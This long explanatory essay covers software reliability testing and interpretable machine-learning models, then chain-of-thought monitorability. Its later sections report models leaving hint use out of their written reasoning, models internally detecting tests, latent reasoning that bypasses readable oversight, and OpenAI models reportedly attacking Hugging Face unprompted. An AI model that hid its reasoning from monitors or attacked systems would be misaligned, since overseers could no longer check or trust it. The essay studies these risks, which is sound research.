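Reliability is easier to demonstrate by testing when a system acts rarely or has a more modest target. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day could meet their standard after about 16 months of testing, if testers could run ten inputs a second. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful test demands would support that figure, which is feasible if each test is short and realistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that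 engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doesn't expect measurement to be practical every time. He also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

These limits apply to proven designs too. A component that has run for ten thousand hours without failing has a much better record than a new one, but that record isn't enough to show that it will fail only once in a billion hours. Designs in very wide use can come closer to demonstrating such a low failure rate. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

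### Driving without a death

Self-driving cars have the same difficulty, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In 2016 the rate in America was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a company's self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. No company was close to that distance in 2016.

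Other evidence, such as simulations or a good understanding of how the car works, can reduce the mileage needed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that this evidence would have to be very strong. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants to show that a system typically runs for a million hours before failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

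A newer method, conservative Bayesian inference, shows more clearly how much of a conclusion comes from such beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could defend in full. With the conservative method, an assessor makes one limited claim, such as being 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The assessor then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the claim. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

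In this example, the least favourable assumption is that the car either only just meets the claim or is very slightly worse than a human driver. After m miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is

θe^(−εm) / [θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−hm)]

where θ is the starting confidence, ε is a tenth of the human death rate and h is the human death rate. Someone who starts at 90% needs about 76 million miles to reach 95%. Someone who starts at 50% needs 300 million, slightly more than in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which used no prior belief at all.

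So good engineering evidence could reduce the driving the company needs to do by some 200 million miles. But if the 90% was just optimism, the company will have skipped those miles without learning whether its cars are safe.

### How new designs get a record

People can build up a record for a new design by starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, since the formula favours the newer design there. A strict ban on unproven designs would have a serious problem, because no new design could ever get a good record, but few engineers want such a ban.

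A trial can be valuable even when the final use is dangerous. Take the earlier example with a loss of 10, and suppose the newer design either always works or never does, with an 80% chance that it works. A trial that settles which is true would let the owner use the newer design if it works and the proven one otherwise. The expected value is 0.80 × 1.7 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 1.45, minus the cost of the trial. Using the proven design without a trial gives 0.45, so the trial is worthwhile if its cost, including any damage from a failure during it, is less than 1.

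Reactor builders traditionally worked in stages. According to Idaho National Laboratory, scientists first tested the principle, then built a prototype that was usually smaller than the final plant, then a demonstration plant for long-term testing, and finally a full-scale plant. Rickover thought this would take too long, because he believed America's enemies were working on nuclear engines too. He went straight to a full-scale prototype in Idaho.

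He also tried more than one technology. According to the Naval Submarine League, his programme tested a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in a full-scale prototype on land and then at sea in the submarine *Seawolf*. The Navy later replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one. So Rickover's objection to paper reactors did not stop him from building very new ones. He wanted engineers to find their mistakes in a real machine, preferably on land.

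Many organisations now track these stages on a technology readiness scale. In one British government version, *TRL Definitions, Descriptions and Supporting Evidence*, a technology reaches level 8 when tests have proven that it works in its final form under the expected conditions. It reaches level 9, the highest, only after successful use in real operations.

The IAEA's draft guide takes a similar approach. A plant may have to run new equipment within cautious limits at first, and can relax them as it gains experience. It might also need a longer start-up period, extra inspections, or a second way of performing the same safety function. Operators can drop the additional monitoring once the results justify it.

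Engineers can also change a trusted design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini favour this, provided that each version stays in use long enough to build a convincing record. But small changes can have unexpected effects. Strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to another part that can't bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to make the software worse as better.

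Staged trials are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. A hospital could run a new system 300 times without a failure and reasonably conclude that it fails less than about 1% of the time in those conditions. That might be enough for a system that books appointments, but 300 trials would give almost no evidence about whether a flight control system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours.

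Waiting for a longer record has drawbacks too, and some affect safety. Littlewood and Strigini cite spacecraft that used old, slow computers with little memory, partly because certifying newer ones took so long. Newer computers might have let programmers use modern methods instead of struggling to save memory. The cautious choice of computer could therefore have made the software less reliable.

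## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Testing alone can't establish very high reliability, so it helps to understand a design as well. Some computer scientists therefore want doctors, judges and others who make high-stakes decisions to use AI models whose workings people can understand.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use interpretable models in the first place. She was objecting to a popular compromise, in which a company keeps its black box and adds a second, simpler model to explain it.

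### The trouble with explaining a black box

An explanation of this kind has to be wrong some of the time because, as Rudin points out, nobody would need the black box if the explanation always agreed with it. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the judge or doctor who relies on it can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also match a black box's outputs but be wrong about how it produces them. American courts use a score called COMPAS to predict whether police will arrest someone again, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, ProPublica's explanation is false, though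 the scores could still be unfair.

Explanations of image networks often leave out too much. A common method highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. In Rudin's example, the method highlights almost the same parts of a husky photograph whether it is explaining "husky" or "flute".

COMPAS also has practical problems. It ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that separately, and some may not know they need to. The score also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will have at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

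*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends the compromise. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, and an interpretable model of the same data had 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers then built new models from the explanations, and these predicted nearly as well as the black box.

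But that is an average, and it doesn't help a judge deciding about one person. The researchers also found that an easily made programming mistake reversed every explanation from one popular tool. They caught it during development, but anyone who adds explanations to a black box has to debug two models instead of one.

### The main kinds of interpretable model

A scoring system gives a few whole-number points for facts about a person and adds them up. Doctors have developed hundreds of them. Rudin's example predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner within three years. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. A table converts the total into a risk:

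| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Take a 22-year-old with ten prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance. The score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the risk is 88.1%. The table follows a standard formula, in which s is the score and p is the risk:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 1)))

A score of 3 gives 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 1/1.135, or 88.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which gives 50%. A defence lawyer could see that age alone accounts for the difference and argue about it.

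A computer chooses the points by searching for the scoring system that best fits past cases, with a penalty for every fact used. With 20 candidate facts and a whole number of points from −10 to 10 for each, there are 21²⁰ possible systems, more than 10²⁶, so it can't try them all. Newer programs can still find the best one, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of facts is moderate. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to do this by hand.

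A sparse decision tree asks a few questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A rule list is a tree with one long branch. A program called CORELS made one from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS picks the list with the lowest value of

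share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it removes at least one percentage point of errors. Older programs choose one question at a time without looking for the best tree overall, and may use 200 conditions where five would be enough.

An additive model replaces the points with curves. If p is the probability of the outcome, the model has the form

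log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a constant, x₁ might be the person's age, and f₁ is a curve showing how much each age raises or lowers the risk. People can look at the curves one at a time. A leading version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), can also include the combined effect of two facts, such as age and blood pressure, which people can view as a heat map.

Adding pairs can make an EBM much more accurate. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several models on six datasets. On one of them, about bicycle hire, an EBM with pairs had about half the typical error of one without them (49 against 100). But Koike complains that the curves and maps are often too jagged for anyone to interpret or check. A replacement made of 15 smooth shapes had an error of 66 on the bicycle data, though it came within 0.02 AUC of the EBM with pairs on all three datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.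 An interpretable kind of model can therefore still be hard to read, and making it easier to read may reduce its accuracy.

For images, the usual choice is a model that bases its output on named concepts, such as the one that estimates "narrowed joint" and "bone spur" before it grades an X-ray. Rudin's group built a related kind, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. The model might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. It actually computes its output by adding up these resemblances, and Rudin reports that such models are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks her group built them from. In both designs, though, a neural network does the first part of the processing, so a radiologist can see that the model found a bone spur but not always why.

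### Why there is often a good simple model

Rudin expects interpretable models to do well because many models often fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large enough, it probably includes a simple one.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes the argument geometrically. It treats every possible model as a point, with similar models close together, and counts a model as good if its error is within a small amount ε of the best. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, and the set of good models has room for four balls of radius δ that don't overlap, then each ball contains a simple model. At least four simple models are therefore good.

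Most of the argument depends on the assumption that simple models are never far from complicated ones. If that assumption is false, even a huge set of good models may not contain a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which develops the theory, acknowledges that its proofs need assumptions like this. The proofs also show only that a simple model exists, and finding it may be hard. "Simple" here can mean something like a shorter equation, which a doctor might still be unable to follow.

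The assumption is more plausible when the outcome depends partly on luck. Whether police arrest someone again is affected by many things that court records leave out, so those records contain few real patterns for a complicated model to find. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that this noise leads analysts to use simpler models and makes more models look equally good. By contrast, it is usually clear whether a photograph shows a cat, but the answer depends on an intricate arrangement of pixels that a short formula can't capture.

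*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different methods on the same data as a quick check. If they all do about equally well, there are probably many good models, and it is worth looking for a simple one.

One drawback of having many good models is that they can disagree about the same person. Two models that each classify 70% of people correctly can disagree about as many as 60% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. A court that chooses between them is deciding who gets rated as dangerous, and it can't base that choice on accuracy because the models are equally accurate.

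### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard and much simpler method. The researchers still decided the network was too risky to try on patients.

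Using another program, whose workings they could read, the researchers had found a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which more than made up for the extra danger from asthma. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them the treatment that was saving them.

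The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew of several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what else the network had learned, so they used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the pattern too, but they could correct it by changing the model's weight for asthma.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It contained 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained additive models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, ahead of two kinds of black-box model built from many decision trees (0.849 and 0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the additive model roughly matched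 it.

The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause. From another graph, they noticed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

More standard testing wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem. The asthma patients in the test set came from the same hospitals and had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated asthma as low risk would have scored better for it. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that the original model was right for an insurer, who wants to know how patients do under normal care, and wrong only for deciding who should get that care.

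The case for interpretable models is sometimes overstated. Nobody used the network on patients, so it harmed no one. The researchers noticed the asthma rule because it was absurd, and they might have accepted a false pattern that looked sensible. A hospital could also use a readable model to find the bad patterns, then train a black box on corrected data. The 1990s researchers rejected such repairs because they couldn't be sure they had found every problem, but reading the additive model doesn't guarantee finding them all either.

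### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin reports that the CORELS rule list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The rule list uses age, prior offences and sex, fits on an index card and is free, while COMPAS needs a paid licence. Courts that pay for COMPAS should have to justify the expense.

The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it from surveys, and judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published the formula. The comparison is a good argument against secrecy and needless complexity, but it doesn't show that three rules would match the best model anyone could train on the same records.

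### How much accuracy interpretable models lose on tables

Both examples use tabular data, which fits in a spreadsheet with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Rudin wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data, and there was good support for this claim at the time. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but an additive model did just as well and won a prize.

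Newer evidence is less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a continually updated comparison on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where each dataset is a match between two methods. The chance that method A beats method B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a rating. Another measure is the average percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's. *TabAbax* (2026) lists the standings in October 2026, and these are some of them:

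| Method | Interpretable? | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | no | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost | no | 1,359 | 18% |
| EBM | yes | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | no | 1,173 | 23% |
| Linear model | yes | 988 | 34% |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against two well-known black boxes, XGBoost and random forests. XGBoost, a very popular method that combines many decision trees, should beat EBM on about 65% of datasets, but the gap in error between them is small. EBM does better than random forests.

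EBM fares much worse against Kumo-Tabular, which should beat it on about 98% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular is one of the new pre-trained tabular models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) explains that developers train these models on large collections of artificial tables. The resulting transformers can make predictions for new tables, but their workings are opaque, although researchers have found some readable structure inside. By November, the leading entry on TabArena, also a pre-trained model, had a rating of 1,998, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

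These models also do well in areas where courts and regulators care about explanations. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared one of them, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, on predicting loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 datasets.

A high win rate can come from small differences. If an interpretable model has an AUC of 0.90, a black box that closes 20% of the gap to a perfect score would have 0.92. In a random sample of 1,000 pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, the black box would put about 20 more pairs in the right order. That gain could matter in a large hospital, but a mistake about asthma could easily cancel it out.

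The TabArena datasets also couldn't reveal such a mistake because, according to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), each dataset's test cases come from the same source as its training cases. Pre-trained models also lead on another collection of 142 datasets in *TabAbax*, but by less. The paper's own pre-trained model should beat XGBoost 67% of the time there, compared with 86% on TabArena.

Rudin also replies that comparisons like these keep the data fixed. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the results of different methods differed by at most 1%. Reading the results, finding errors and rebuilding the data helped far more, and the best final models were simple. This is a good reason to start with a readable model, though a team could then train a black box on the improved data.

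Finding a good interpretable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and a method that searches for short equations did best at predicting amounts, but no method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes. The methods that aim for very small models took much longer to train. Researchers are also trying to build readable neural networks for tabular data. One such network, *XNNTab* (2025), came close to the performance of black-box models on most of the datasets it was tested on.

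Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. On many tabular datasets, this rule would now allow the newest pre-trained models because they outperform interpretable ones. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. That proposal looks better today, since hospitals and courts would at least know how much accuracy they were gaining.

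### Images and language

Rudin wrote that she had never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. But she had worked mostly on medicine, criminal justice, power grids and credit, where the variables in the data are often meaningful on their own.

A single pixel in an image means almost nothing by itself. An additive model could give every pixel its own curve, but if a tumour were an inch further to the left, it would darken different pixels and the curves would be useless. Language is hard for a similar reason. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but what it reverses depends on the other words, so no scoring system can summarise a patient's notes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes a general pattern in which deep neural networks usually do best where data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive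 on tables, especially small ones.

The pneumonia model partly avoided this difficulty because people had already read the X-rays. The 46 facts it used included their findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around it. If a hospital wants a computer to read the X-rays, it will probably need a neural network for that step, even if an interpretable model then adds up the findings. Developers of language models mostly aim for partial interpretability too, for example by having the models write out their reasoning.

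Imperfect explanations are more useful for detecting when a model relies on the wrong information. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images to indicate the type of X-ray machine. She accepts that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this. It would have shown that the network was using the corner of the image instead of the lungs, which would be enough for a radiologist to distrust it.

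### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see the model's formula and others couldn't, and the formula used either two facts about each apartment or eight. For nearly every apartment, the prediction was the same in every version.

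In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box, even though the model did better than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants when the researchers reduced the prices to normal American levels.

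The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but only among those who weren't warned about the odd apartment. When a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, seeing the formula made no clear difference. The researchers think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the apartment itself.

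This is good evidence that showing people a formula can backfire. But the participants were members of the public doing a short task, and doctors who use a model every day might learn to read it better. The black box was also the same simple formula, hidden from view, so the experiments can't show how people would cope with the stranger mistakes of a large neural network.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked made somewhat smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), a mathematical study, finds that decision-makers who care enough about looking competent can make less accurate final decisions with an interpretable AI than with an opaque one. That result isn't enough reason to change how a hospital works,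 but it could be relevant to doctors and judges, who do care about their reputations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't conclude that people should avoid readable models. They invented the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing that the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Much like the researchers who found the asthma rule, they had time to study the model and were looking for its weaknesses. For everyday users, they suggest showing the formula only when someone asks for it, warning about unusual cases, and having people write down their own estimate first.

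## The case for building advanced AI so that it can be inspected

Summarising a patient's notes or writing a computer program takes a large neural network, but people can examine much more of some large networks than of others. Some researchers therefore accept that advanced AI will be complicated, and want developers to choose whichever powerful design is easiest to inspect, even if it is somewhat less capable.

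Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Taken literally, this would forbid a huge improvement that made a model very slightly harder to inspect. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes the milder claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

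The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of what inspection is worth. The newer design had an 80% chance of success, and a success was worth 1.7. With a loss of 10 from a failure, its expected value was −0.64, against 0.45 for the proven design. If inspection stopped three out of four failures before they did any harm, the newer design's expected value would rise to 0.80 × 1.7 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.86. It would still narrowly beat the proven design even if making it inspectable cut the value of a success to 1.2. If a failure caused a loss of only 1, making the newer design inspectable would be worthwhile only if a success were still worth at least about 1.5. These figures overstate the value of inspection, because they ignore false alarms and assume that a failure causes no loss if someone stops it.

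### How a model passes its reasoning along

Each layer of a transformer can use results only from the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones. A model with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 calculations in a row before it has to produce a token. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes a single pass through the layers as broad but shallow thinking.

Written reasoning gets around the limit. The model adds each token it produces to the text, and the whole text then influences the next pass from the bottom layer up. A problem with 500 steps, each depending on the one before, would take a 100-layer model at least five passes. Between passes, only text goes from the top of the model back to the bottom, and people can read that text.

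Latent reasoning sends internal numbers back instead. COCONUT, the experimental method described earlier, does this from the top of the model. A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, does it partway up. As Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains, it passes the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before producing any text. If p layers run once and a block of b layers runs r times, the depth of the calculation is

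p + br

A looped model can still write out its reasoning between passes, but it doesn't have to do so as often. At a depth of 200, it has to feed text back to the bottom only twice to solve the 500-step problem, and at a depth of 500 it doesn't have to at all. Real models write far more than this minimum, but the minimum matters because they can't leave it out.

### What latent reasoning has achieved

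Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced COCONUT in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and taught it to write out its reasoning. Then, in stages, they replaced the written steps with internal ones, starting from the beginning of each solution. The table gives the share of correct answers on two of their tests, with the average number of tokens or internal steps in brackets.

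| Test | No reasoning steps | Written reasoning | COCONUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) |
| Logic puzzles that need planning | 76.7% | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) |

COCONUT did much better on the puzzles, where it helps to keep several possible routes open. On mathematics it used a third of the steps but got fewer answers right. So latent reasoning can work, but in 2024 nobody had much reason to give up written reasoning for it.

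Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a larger looped model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It had 3.5 billion weights and eight layers, four of which formed the loop. Running the loop 32 times gave it a depth of 4 + 4 × 32 = 132 layers. Its scores on reasoning tests kept improving as the loop ran more times, until it was doing as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights.

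The model saved a lot of memory this way, but its extra loops still required computing power. Kahn reports that, in some studies, looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. These figures depend heavily on which models the researchers compared and how many loops they ran. They aren't measurements of any commercial system.

People may also learn to read some of the internal numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to turn another's internal numbers into words, and a third to turn the words back into numbers. If the numbers come back nearly unchanged, the words must have kept most of the information. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internal numbers indicated that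 it was being tested, though the model hadn't written this.

But the training rewards any description that lets the third model recover the numbers, even if it is false, so the researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods. This checking is harder than reading what a model wrote, and a hospital would need a specialist to do it.

### Weighing the architecture

The best-known statement of the case for keeping reasoning in words is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working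 as intended.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers count the loss of readable reasoning as a disadvantage when they choose a design. It doesn't propose a ban on latent reasoning, and it acknowledges that people who read a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak said the field had been lucky that models reason in ordinary language. Korbak thought a move to architectures that reason internally was probably the most worrying of several threats to this.

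There is good evidence that written reasoning helps people check a model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and they did better when the reasoning was longer.

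The same researchers found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power overall. A developer can therefore make a system easier to inspect without adopting a new architecture. The extra computing may be worthwhile in a hospital or a power station.

Written reasoning also helps after an accident. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

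### Whether the writing matches the calculation

All this is much less useful if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often written reasoning leaves out something important. They asked models the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

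In another experiment, a model was trained in settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Other tests give much lower rates of failure. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must have made up at least one argument. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. This method catches only outright contradictions, so the true rate of misleading reasoning is probably higher.

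Korbak and colleagues have a good reply to the hint experiments. A model can follow a simple hint without intermediate steps, so it need not write about it. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through intermediate steps to use the hint, it nearly always wrote them down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the general point that on hard enough tasks the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the calculation.

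This reply depends on what counts as hard, which has changed a great deal in 2026. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

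A separate estimate agrees fairly well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time. For Astra without written reasoning, that length is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

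Many safety-critical decisions take less than 40 minutes. A pharmacist can check a drug dose in a few minutes, so a model like Astra may well be able to do it without writing out its reasoning. It could write an explanation, but the hospital would have little assurance that this described the actual calculation. Written reasoning is likely to be more reliable for long tasks, such as planning a course of treatment from hundreds of pages of records.

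### Astra and the state of inspection in late 2026

Astra's architecture may partly explain why it can do so much without writing out its reasoning. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. He put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

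If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on very long problems. A factor of two still matters, because in the 500-step example it could halve the number of times the model must write something. A deeper ordinary transformer would have the same effect, so any danger depends on how much calculation the model can do between tokens, not on looping itself.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) also gives three reasons unrelated to architecture why monitoring might become harder. First, better general training makes models more capable without written reasoning. Second, models are getting better at controlling what they write. Third, OpenAI has a rule against rewarding or punishing a model for its reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide bad intentions. That rule is harder to keep now that models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems,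 because OpenAI does have to supervise the messages.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) confirmed that better general training improves reasoning without written steps, and found that some architectural changes do too. Architecture therefore matters more than Pachocki's first reply suggested. But even if a developer avoided every such change, its models would still become harder to monitor as they improved.

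AISI had warned about this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews. By December its own tests supported the warning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

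This is a serious problem for OpenAI in particular. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of the company's main evidence that Astra behaves well comes from reading its reasoning. The Stack reports that Korbak, who was working at OpenAI when it released Astra, wrote on X that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their written reasoning better predicts what they will do. It worked whether or not a model's reasoning had already become hard to monitor. The researchers don't yet know whether the improvement will last through further training, or as models get better at working without written steps.

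### Setting most of the weights to zero

Written reasoning leaves the network itself opaque, but OpenAI has also tried to make the network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. A neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would then have about two, few enough that a person might work out what it does.

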